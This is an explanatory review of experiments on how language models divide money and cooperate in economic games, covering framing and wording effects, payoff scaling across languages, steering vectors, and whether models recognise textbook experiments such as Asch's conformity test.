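*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did vary the exchange rates as GPT-4o and three other models each divided 100 points between themselves and another player 25 times. The models scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on an index of how well choices fit the maximisation of some utility function, where 1 is a perfect fit. People have scored between 0.86 and 0.97 in similar experiments. Within a single description, then, the models' choices were consistent enough to look like preferences.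 However, a model that gave away 50 points every time, whatever the exchange rate, would also get a perfect score.

### The same division as a sale of yen

Cook and colleagues also tried to make the models more selfish. They gave the models 60 invented personas, such as a secretary or an accountant. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in any other model's. Retelling the game as a different kind of transaction, which they call masking, had a larger effect.

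In one of these retellings, the user has come back from Japan with yen and can offer them to an acquaintance at a discount of p. If the acquaintance refuses, the user exchanges the yen at full value. A discount of p transfers the same share of the money as an offer of p in the original game, so the payoffs are the same if the buyer values the yen at the market rate. In other versions, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, or a trader can sell a currency position at a discount.

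The models were now giving advice or a forecast to someone else, so the closest comparison is with advising Player A. The table again shows average offers when the models were not asked for a rationale.

| Model | Advising Player A | Selling yen to an acquaintance | Two landlord versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% and 6% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16% and 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% and 23% |
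| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% and 28% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% and 12% |

Most offers fell, even though the new prompts didn't include the reminder about points. But Phi 4 offered as much in the yen version as in the original, and Gemma 3 became more generous in the landlord versions. Cook and colleagues also report that both Llama models' offers fell to zero in the yen and currency-trading versions. Scout had offered only 1% when advising Player A, so its drop is large only compared with the 45% it offered when playing as Player A.

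In one of the landlord prompts, the model has to predict a decision rather than make one. The user is a tenant planning a budget and asks how large a rent reduction the landlord will offer. A model can predict a small reduction on the assumption that landlords are rarely generous, regardless of how it would divide the money itself.

The retellings also change who owns the money. The original prompts describe a pot that the players must divide, but in the yen version the money already belongs to the seller, and any discount is a gift. This kind of change affects people too. Bergh and Wichardt gave 276 Swedish students three descriptions of the same dictator game. When the instructions said that Person A got 100 kronor and could keep "his/her money" or give some away, students gave 35% on average. When Person A's task was to distribute 100 kronor between the two people, students gave 52%. These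 students were also more likely to see the task as dividing money rather than giving away their own.

That 17-point difference is about as large as OLMo 2's fall in the yen version. People's gifts may therefore be stable when the wording is bland, but not when it changes whose money they think it is. Part of the effect on models could come from the same response to ownership. This would still be the preference route, since ownership changes what seems proper without changing what the receiver can do.

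The yen prompt also provides a much cleaner test of a social label, because the researchers changed only "acquaintance" to "best friend". Across five models, this moved the average offer by at most about 2 percentage points, and never significantly. Asking for a rationale had a much larger effect on OLMo 2, lowering its offer by 21 points. GPT-4 cooperated when Lorè and Heydari cast it as a friend, but here the buyer was the user's friend rather than the model's, so the two results don't directly conflict. The yen result does suggest that the word "friend" has little effect unless the prompt also changes the model's role or goal.

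### Small changes in wording

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) used a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the split. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, one at a time.

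The models usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they mostly gave away more than half, which the Fehr–Schmidt function can't explain for a player who dislikes having less than the other player. Qwen 2.5 was the exception and kept more for itself than the other models did.

Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference. The long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, while Claude's prompt had no significant effect. These prompts contain general instructions for a chatbot rather than a story about the game, so a developer could unintentionally change how an agent divides money.

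Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split when the researchers changed the instructions, amount or unit. Gemini's offers varied widely. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Because the receiver can't act in a dictator game, beliefs about the receiver's response can't explain the difference. It would also be odd to call it a preference, since an abbreviation gives nobody a reason to be more generous. A framing effect in this game may therefore reflect an arbitrary response to the text or a change in what the model treats as desirable.

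The answer format can also matter. Wang and colleagues found that replacing an open question with a list of options significantly changed all four models' answers in about half of their games, including the dictator game.

Wording also affects how models judge divisions made by someone else. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that models approved of fewer divisions when the question used the word "fair" instead of "acceptable", much as people do. This effect is easier to justify, because someone can reasonably accept a share they consider unfair. Advanced reasoning models were less sensitive to the change in wording.

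### Preferences or expected answers

The strongest evidence that something like a preference is involved comes from an experiment on the models' internal activity. Cook and colleagues used the currency-trading story to compare a model's activity when the prompt called it "a rationally optimizing agent" with its activity when the prompt called it "a fair and equitable agent". They then added the difference, known as a control vector, to the model's activity while it played the original dictator game, and offers moved towards zero. When they subtracted it, offers moved towards half, and at extreme strengths even Gemma 3 began to share.

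A vector made from one story changed behaviour in another, so the models' choices in both must depend partly on the same internal features. These features could represent how much weight to give fairness. They could also represent what kind of answer is expected, since the researchers built the vector from explicit descriptions of how the agent should behave.

That second possibility could explain much of the behaviour in the original game. A model has no use for the money, so it loses nothing by sharing it. It may treat the prompt as an economics exercise and try to give the expected answer, which could be either the selfish equilibrium or the equal split that people tend to approve of. Gemma 3 defended its offers of zero as the "rational self-interested strategy", while Phi 4 defended its larger offers as closer to human behaviour. Cook and colleagues found references to the academic literature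 in the models' reasoning, and they think masking worked partly by steering the models away from that literature. If so, the change in offers reflects which answer the models thought was expected as much as how much they value the other player's money.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in eight models, including GPT-5.4. The researchers used a standard questionnaire that measures how much weight people give to another person's payoff by having them choose between divisions of money. One prompt asked the model to choose as a participant, and the other asked it to predict a participant's choice. The models' scores depended on the prompt and on the order of the options. The researchers concluded that the scores reflected the task more than stable social preferences.

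They also supplied a preference through the prompt, giving the models questionnaire scores from real people. The models then played a game in which two players take turns choosing either to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Models given more prosocial scores generally stopped less often, as more prosocial people do. A prompt can therefore give a model a concern for the other player that carries over into a different game, even if the model shows no stable concern of its own.

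## Multiplying the payoffs while the words stay the same

Most of the experiments so far changed the description of a game, but researchers have also kept the words fixed and changed the numbers. The simplest way is to multiply every payoff by the same positive number, the stake multiplier m. If m = 10, a prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0 becomes one with payoffs of 100, 60, 20 and 0. The ranking of the outcomes stays the same, and the K index is 0.4 in both games.

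A player that perfectly maximises its own payoff should ignore m. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting earns m(2 + 2q) more than cooperating, which is positive for any positive m. A player who also cares about the other's money should ignore m too, because the weight α it must put on that money before it cooperates depends only on ratios between payoffs, which m doesn't change.

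A player who makes mistakes might react to m if mistakes become rarer the more payoff they lose. When m is tiny, the two actions are worth almost the same, so the player chooses nearly at random. As m grows, a selfish player defects more and a sufficiently altruistic one cooperates more. Economists usually model this with the logit choice formula. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) reports little support for the predicted effect of payoff size among people playing games whose only equilibrium requires both players to randomise.

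Multiplying the payoffs is therefore an odd test of payoff-sensitivity, since an agent that follows its incentives perfectly would not change its behaviour. Changing the ratios between the payoffs, or the game itself, as Lorè and Heydari did, is more direct. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) changed the ratios in a three-player public goods game. Each player could contribute 10 units, and the experimenters multiplied the total by r and shared it equally. A contributor got back 10r/3 of their own 10 units, so they lost 6.3 units by contributing when r was 1.1, 3.3 when it was 2.0, and 0.3 when it was 2.9. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large all contributed more often as r rose. Each condition had only six to ten runs, but we would expect this response from agents that weigh what they lose by cooperating.

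### A human experiment and its rerun on models

In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (2016), Yamagishi, Li and colleagues gave each player x yen to keep or hand over, and doubled any money handed over. The payoffs are T = 3x, R = 2x, P = x and S = 0, so K is 1/3 for any x. In one experiment, 162 Japanese students played 30 of these games with x set to 100, 200 or 400. They had a new partner for each game and received no feedback. They cooperated less when x was larger.

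Cooperation also fell as the stakes rose in an experiment with 479 adults and stakes of 300, 800 and 1,500 yen. When both players moved at once, 84.6% of the adults cooperated for the smallest stake. Larger stakes also reduced cooperation among second movers who knew that the first mover had cooperated, so the fear of being exploited can't be the whole explanation. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that people like to think of themselves as moral, and cooperate to keep that self-image when doing so costs them the least money.

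People seem to respond to how a stake compares with the others on offer. The adults under 25 cooperated 47% of the time and the students 45%, although the adults' stakes were nearly four times as large on average. When each person sees only one stake, its size usually has little effect. On the American television show *Friend or Foe*, for example, cooperation didn't vary with the prize, which ranged from $200 to $16,000. Where researchers do find an effect, people tend to become less generous as stakes rise. *Economic Games on the Internet* reports that average dictator offers fell from 43.8% in a hypothetical game to 33.2% in one with a real $1 stake. Contributions to a public good didn't change significantly.

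Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, reran the students' experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0. They told each model to imagine being a Japanese college student and had it play three games in a row, one at each stake. They repeated this sequence 400 times with each model. The models had to answer with a single letter. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
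|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini moved in the opposite direction from the students, and GPT-4 hardly moved. But all three models cooperated most in the first game they played and least in the last, whatever the stakes. Polachek and colleagues used four of the six possible orders, and the 100-yen game came first or last in all of them. If the models' cooperation dropped mainly in the last game, the order could have produced part of the apparent rise.

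Polachek and colleagues also tested a second set of instructions that kept the payoffs the same but called the options Strategy A and Strategy B from the start. With this wording, GPT-4 never cooperated, and GPT-3.5 cooperated 46.7% of the time at 400 yen, 17 percentage points less than with the first wording. Quadrupling the stakes with the first wording had raised GPT-3.5's cooperation by 11 points.

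### Ten rounds at different stakes

The larger experiments on stakes use FAIRGAME, a program that runs games between language models. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *FAIRGAME* and found that outcomes depended on the model, the prompt's language and the personality given to the agents. Huynh and colleagues used it to run a repeated prisoner's dilemma about two suspects, in which the payoffs are penalties that each agent should minimise.

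| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 10 | 2 |

Each cell shows the agent's own penalty before multiplication. Option A is defection, because it gives the lower penalty whatever the other agent does, and B is cooperation. K is again 0.4. The option names are neutral, but the prompt also tells a crime story and includes either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Both agents know there will be ten rounds, so two selfish agents should defect throughout.

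Huynh and colleagues set the payoff multiplier m to 0.1, 1 and 10, and wrote the prompts in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, Mistral Large defected more when they were large, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

Most of the same researchers then extended the experiment to five languages and 1,800 games. In an earlier version of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, they reported that all three models cooperated more at m = 1 and m = 10 than at m = 0.1. Claude's cooperation rose by about 25 points, while Mistral's barely changed. The effect was statistically clear but small, with the stakes accounting for about 2.5% of the variation in the agents' strategies.

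Three small open models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, played 30 rounds with m between 0.01 and 1,000. They cooperated most at m = 1 and m = 10. Cooperation stopped rising at m = 100 and m = 1,000, and in some cases fell.

### Recognising a strategy from ten moves

The researchers wanted to know how often each agent cooperated and what rule it was following. They considered four standard strategies for repeated games, each of which requires memory of only the previous round.

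| Situation | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | C | D | C | C |
| After both cooperated | C | D | C | C |
| After only the other defected | C | D | D | D |
| After only this player defected | C | D | C | D |
| After both defected | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-Tat copies the other player's last move. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift repeats its own last move if the result was good and switches if it was bad.

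The researchers trained a neural network to recognise these strategies from the sequence of moves in a game. The training data were 10,000 artificial games, 2,500 for each strategy, some with 5% of the moves flipped at random. The network identified the strategy with about 98% accuracy. The researchers then used it to label the language models' games and kept only the labels with at least 90% confidence. Among these, the share of Always Defect for the three larger models fell from about 39% at m = 0.1 to 18% at m = 10.

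The network's high accuracy applies to artificial players that use one of the four strategies. A language model may use none of them, and ten moves often fit several strategies. If both agents cooperate in every round, each one's moves fit every strategy except Always Defect.

In the current version of the paper, the researchers classify strategies more carefully. They first check which strategies fit a player's moves exactly, and use the network only to choose among those or to find the closest match when none fits. No strategy fitted exactly in 94.6% of the cases labelled Tit-for-Tat and 97.1% of those labelled Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, so these two labels mean little more than that an agent sometimes cooperated and sometimes didn't. The labels Always Cooperate and Always Defect are more reliable, but no strategy fitted exactly in 40% and 64% of those cases, respectively.

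### Why the evolutionary model predicts defection

The researchers compared these shares with a model from evolutionary game theory. It has a population of 100 players, each of whom uses one of the four strategies. Now and then a player compares their payoff with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. If the other person earns d more at m = 1, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × m × d)),

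where β, which the researchers set to 0.1, measures how strongly success attracts imitators. With d = 4, the probability is 51% at m = 0.1 and 98% at m = 10. Larger stakes therefore make the better-paid strategy spread more reliably. With occasional errors in play, that strategy is Always Defect, and its predicted share rises from 38% at m = 0.1 to 97% at m = 10.

The language models moved the other way, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because its prediction depends on players copying one another. In the theory, m appears only multiplied by β, so raising the stakes has the same effect as making players readier to imitate success. GPT-4o doesn't copy richer players between games, so the theory doesn't predict its behavior. Another standard model, with an infinite population and no chance, predicts that m changes only how fast strategies spread. The earlier version of the paper presented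 the result as a direct contradiction of the theory, but the researchers now call the comparison a descriptive contrast.

### Newer models disagree about the stakes

The current version of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* uses data collected in August and September 2026. Five newer models played 10,000 games with ten values of m, and each agent saw only one value. The table gives cooperation rates for seven of the ten values.

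| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 64.4% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 87.2% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% |

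Every model's cooperation changed with m by more than chance would explain, but not in the same direction. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more at high stakes, as the older models had. Gemini and Qwen3 cooperated somewhat less, and Claude cooperated about as much at the highest stakes as at the lowest. The average effect of the stakes across models was no longer significant when the researchers left out Grok. Higher stakes generally increased cooperation in the earlier experiments, but not in this one.

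Much of the response appeared in the first round, when an agent had seen only the instructions and the table of penalties. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the ten values of m, so the history of play can't be the only cause.

The results don't look like errors that shrink as the stakes grow, either. An agent that made such errors should choose almost at random at m = 0.01, whatever its personality, but Qwen3 cooperated about 3% of the time when told it was cooperative and about 93% when told it was selfish. Its moves were also more regular at low stakes. Exactly one of the four strategies fitted them in 77% of cases at m = 0.01, but in only 42% at m = 1,000.

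### Selfish agents that cooperate

Qwen3 and Grok both had the two personalities the wrong way round at every value of m. The researchers suggest the crime story is ambiguous, because a cooperative suspect might cooperate with the police instead of with the other suspect.

The models may also have read the penalties as rewards. Option B would then be the dominant action, earning 10 rather than A's 6 if the other agent chose A, and 2 rather than A's 0 if it chose B. The best joint outcome would be for both agents to choose A. A selfish agent that misread the table this way would choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative agent might well choose A.

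With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, selfish agents cooperated more than cooperative ones only at m = 0.01 and m = 0.1, where no penalty in the table is larger than 1. The selfish Gemini agents cooperated 58 points more than the cooperative ones at m = 0.1, but 12 points less at m = 0.25. Huynh and colleagues had already suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was trying to maximise its penalties at m = 0.1 in Vietnamese. Small numbers may therefore have changed how some models interpreted the task. An experimenter could check this by asking each model which of the four outcomes is best for it, or by rerunning the game with rewards instead of penalties.

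### The language of the prompt

An accurate translation of a prompt changes the words but keeps the payoffs. Huynh and colleagues found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. In the newer data, at m = 1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86% of rounds in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. Grok cooperated far more than Claude in Vietnamese (99% against 26%) but less in Chinese (54% against 69%), so the ranking of the models also depended on the language.

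On average, though, the model mattered much more. The researchers calculated a cooperation rate for each combination of model, language and m, then estimated how much of the variation among these rates came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Stakes | 5.8% |
| Model and language combined | 17.0% |
| Model and stakes combined | 17.9% |
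| Language and stakes combined | 3.6% |
| Everything else | 8.7% |

The combined rows show interactions. Language has a small effect by itself because it shifts different models in different directions, as it did with Grok and Claude.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but mistakenly told the agent to maximise its reward. The mistake was in FAIRGAME's published templates, and the researchers kept it so that their results would be comparable. This makes it risky to attribute the results in those languages to culture, as the earlier papers did when they referred to "linguistic-cultural priming". The gaps between English, French and Vietnamese are better evidence that translation alone can change a model's choices.

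The effect of the stakes also varied by language. In English, Grok's cooperation rose from 14% at m = 0.01 to 100% at m = 1,000, while in Chinese it rose from 39% to 66%. An experimenter who tested only in English would have overestimated how much the stakes affect Grok's cooperation in general.

### Alignment training or the look of the numbers

In the earlier version of their paper, the researchers attributed the rise in cooperation mainly to alignment training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of. They argued that this training makes models considerate, and that this consideration shows most when the penalties are heavy. They also suggested that models had learned from human writing to cooperate more when more is at stake.

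Neither explanation fits the newer results well. If training models to be considerate were the main cause, models trained that way should move in roughly the same direction. Training could still explain the differences between models, since companies train them differently, and the researchers propose comparing versions of one open model from before and after this training. Imitation of people is also doubtful, because the people in Yamagishi and colleagues' experiments cooperated less at higher stakes. Those who saw only one stake, as each of these agents did, usually reacted very little to its size.

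Large numbers might instead signal that the situation is serious. The share of agents that never cooperated fell from 21.3% at m = 0.01 to 8.9% at m = 1,000, but it fell most steeply at the bottom of the range. Grok's cooperation rose by 37 points between m = 0.1 and m = 0.25, and was about the same at m = 10 and m = 1,000, with a dip between them. The penalties stand for years in prison, so the worst outcome ranges from about five weeks at m = 0.01 to 10,000 years at m = 1,000. If agents were responding to seriousness, we might expect an increase from one year to a hundred to matter more than an increase from one year to two and a half.

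The steep change near m = 0.1 suggests that numbers below 1 have a separate effect. Their formatting doesn't seem to be the reason, at least for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by about 1 point, while going from m = 0.1 to m = 1 changed it by almost 10.

The researchers suggest a version of the game in which the prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers. Changing the unit would test the seriousness explanation more directly. An experimenter could state the penalties at m = 0.1 in days instead of years, so that 0.2 years became 73 days, without changing the stakes. If an agent's choices changed, it would be reacting to the size of the number, and a company that paid such an agent in cents instead of dollars might get different behaviour for the same money.

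## Recognising a textbook experiment

A model may identify a famous game or experiment and give the response associated with it, rather than respond to the payoffs or the story. This is called recognition. Many textbooks and papers describe the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and the Community Game, including what players ought to do and what people actually did, and language models learn from much of this text.

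A language model trained on descriptions of a classic experiment could reproduce its result without simulating anyone, although researchers once took such results as a sign that models could simulate people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models play the participants in four well-known studies, including the ultimatum game and Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. Recent models reproduced the published findings in three of them. In the fourth, some models' answers were unrealistically accurate.

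### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate recognition of an experiment from other causes of a model's behaviour. One test adapts Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity. Asch's participants had the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth, but first they heard several actors all give the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about 37% of the time.

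In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model answers. Some prompts mention a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and others describe the same task as routine group work. Bose also varied the content, using line lengths in the textbook version and strings of invented symbols in the new one. The table shows how often each model went along with the group, out of about 120 answers per cell.

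| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group without the experiment's name. With the name and the original lines, it conformed more than twice as often as people do. It doesn't seem to have misjudged the lines, because in some answers it gave the correct match and then went with the group. Replacing the lines with symbols halved the effect, so part of it depended on the familiar material. The two Llama models hardly ever conformed.

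Llama 3.3 70B did conform when Bose combined the name with a sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. It followed the group in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols, as we would expect if it remembered the line experiment. The Llama models found the symbols harder, with error rates of up to 10% when working alone. But a model has more reason to trust the group when the task is harder, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. With the same sentence, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of trials with lines and 85.8% with symbols.

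### Gains and losses

Bose's experiment on risk tests whether a model responds to a change of wording that leaves the outcomes the same. It isn't a game, because it involves a single decision with no other player. In the original problem, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does.

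The two versions describe the same programmes, but people tend to choose the certain one when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses. Bose measured the effect as

Pr(certain option, gain version) − Pr(certain option, loss version),

which is about 0.50 in people.

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option in both versions, so there was almost no framing effect (0.020 for the disease problem and 0.019 for an invented logistics problem). When the prompt named it, the effect rose to 0.619 for the disease problem and 0.787 for the logistics problem. An experimenter who used only the named prompts would have concluded that the model was more susceptible to framing than people are.

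The effect was larger for the logistics story (0.787) than for the disease story (0.619). A model that had memorised only the published figures should have shown a larger effect for the disease story. Instead, gpt-oss-120B may have learned the general lesson, that people avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses, and applied it to new material. Changing the content of an experiment therefore doesn't rule out imitation. But Bose used only one story of each kind, so the difference could be due to something particular about the logistics story.

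Another one-sentence personality reversed the effect. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect was −0.319 for the disease and −0.456 for logistics. The sentence doesn't mention risk, so the model may have picked answers to contradict the expected result. Without the experiment's name, the same sentence changed the difference between the versions much less (0.037 and −0.144).

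### Does the name act as an instruction?

Bose points out that naming an experiment may work as an instruction. "Asch conformity experiment" includes the word "conformity", and a model that tends to follow instructions could treat this as a request to conform, even if it had learned nothing about Asch. This explanation works less well for the risk experiment, because mentioning framing doesn't indicate which option to choose in either version. A model would need to have learned something about the usual result to reproduce it.

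Naming a famous effect in the prompt didn't always produce it, either. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it, according to the figure that Bose uses. gpt-oss-120B showed almost no sign of this sunk-cost effect, whether or not the prompt named it, though this may be because the prompts stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Naming this effect didn't shift gpt-oss-120B's estimates of facts it had already learned.

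Giving an experiment the wrong label would better test whether models follow the label. Bose has proposed this test but not yet run it. If a model anchored on irrelevant numbers in a conformity task labelled an anchoring study, it would be following the label rather than identifying the experiment.

Bose's results also don't show that models imitate textbook experiments when the prompt doesn't name them. The prompts closest to an ordinary experiment had textbook content but no name, and on these gpt-oss-120B neither conformed nor showed a framing effect. Either it didn't recognise the experiments, or it recognised them and didn't copy the results. Four of the five completed experiments used only this model. The fifth, on conformity, also tested two others, and the name alone had no effect on them.

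### Familiar words with the payoffs swapped

There is better evidence that models recognise games. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the smaller Mistral Nemo on the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators each get 1 year in prison, and two defectors each get 3. If only one player defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator gets 5 years. Ong then swapped the results of the two actions, so that, for example, two players who chose "defect" would get 1 year each.

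The swapped version is the same game with the action names exchanged, so a model that follows the payoffs should exchange its choices too. If it always chose "cooperate" in the original, it should always choose "defect" in the swapped version.

Ong used three wordings. The first named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third described a competition in which players lose dollars and choose X or Y. The table shows how often the models chose "defect", or Y in the third wording, before and after the swap, in about 20 runs per condition.

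| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answer only | Mistral Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral Nemo, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Unnamed | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Neutral | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

Under the named wording, neither model ever changed its choice. In the reasoning Ong quotes, both chose Tit-for-Tat because it tends to do well in this game, and Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating. But after the swap, the option called "cooperate" was the selfish one, because it gave a player less time in prison whatever the other did.

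GPT-4o also recognised the unnamed game as a prisoner's dilemma. Its response correctly stated that two players who chose "defect" would now get only 1 year each, but still treated a lone defector as going free. It adapted less often when it reasoned first, perhaps because reasoning gave it more opportunity to draw on memorised material. With so few runs, the difference between 35% and 70% could also be chance.

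The neutral wording changed the name, the setting, the actions and the unit at once, so we can't tell which words triggered the memory. In the swapped neutral game, GPT-4o described Y as "cooperation", which Ong takes as a sign that some influence remained. But Y was the cooperative choice in that game, because the players lost the least in total if both chose it. Recognising a game from its payoffs can help a model play well, but a model that recognises a game from its words can also stop reading the payoffs properly. This may have happened in Lorè and Heydari's experiment, when GPT-4 took other games for a prisoner's dilemma.

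Stronger models seem to depend less on action names. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) kept the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma but gave the actions the names used in Stag Hunt. The stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent.

The models had more trouble when the payoffs of rock–paper–scissors changed. In the usual game, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points won and lost when paper beats rock, which moves the equilibrium to 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, even though the payoffs for scissors stay the same. Many models still played each action close to a third of the time. An opponent could win an average of about two-thirds of a point per round against them by always playing paper.

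### Computing an answer or recalling one

A model can still recognise a well-known game after its payoffs are changed. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating new games at random. Each game was a table of whole numbers between −9 and 9, with no name or story. The games were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain was the other's loss. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to state how often each player should choose each action. Because the tables were new, it was very unlikely to have memorised the answers and had to work them out.

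The researchers scored each answer by how much the players could gain by departing from it. Let A be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let p and q be the proposed probabilities for the row and column players. The exploitability is

E = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ.

The first term is the most the row player could earn against q. The second is the lowest payoff the column player could hold the row player to, given p. The two are equal only at an equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divided E by twice the range of payoffs and counted any result below 0.10 as a success.

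Matching pennies shows how a remembered answer can fail this test. Each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. If a match on heads pays the row player 3 instead of 1, both should choose heads only a third of the time. If a model still answers one half, E = 1 − 0 = 1. The payoffs range from −1 to 3, so the score is 0.125 and the answer fails.

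The researchers report that Qwen3.5-9B had perfect accuracy on textbook games. But it succeeded on only 34% of two-by-two games, 18% of three-by-three games and 2% of five-by-five games, even though they counted the best of four attempts. The simple rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad solved 72% of the two-by-two games.

Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%. If the model could follow a general method, the examples should have helped, or at least done no harm. The researchers suggest that it instead tried to match each new game to a template. It may have copied patterns from the example answers, but the experiment doesn't show exactly what went wrong.

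Further training on solved two-by-two and three-by-three games raised the model's success rate on five-by-five games to 61%, although it had never practised on games that large. Reordering the rows and columns, which leaves the payoffs unchanged, barely affected the quality of the trained model's answers. The researchers also hid three-by-three games in twelve-by-twelve tables by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The trained model solved 95% of these, but only about 1% of ordinary twelve-by-twelve games. A model that was only recalling answers would be unlikely to do this.

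The contrast with textbook games is imperfect because many of them, including the prisoner's dilemma, aren't zero-sum, and because naming an action is easier than stating exact probabilities. Format can also cause failures, since a second model, Qwen3-32B, gave a usable answer only 8% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B is small by 2026 standards, so its results are poor evidence about whether leading models can do the calculation.

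### How recognition can mislead an experimenter

A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may have compared the payoffs or repeated a memorised standard answer. Both would produce the high defection rate that *GT-HarmBench* found in games without stories, so a memorised answer can look like sensitivity to payoffs.

Recognising the experiment can also make a model look kind. The textbook answer to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but the best-known strategy for repeated play is Tit-for-Tat, which is why Ong's models cooperated. Knowledge of the same literature could produce selfish or cooperative choices, depending on which strategy the prompt leads the model to recall.

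A label effect can also be an imitation. A model trained on descriptions of the Community Game and the Wall Street Game may cooperate more under the Community name because people did so in the published result. Matching the size of the human effect wouldn't show that the cause was the same, or how the model would respond to friendly wording in a real negotiation, where it has no published result to copy. Bose's risk experiment shows how much this could matter, since mentioning the experiment was enough to turn almost no effect into one larger than people's.

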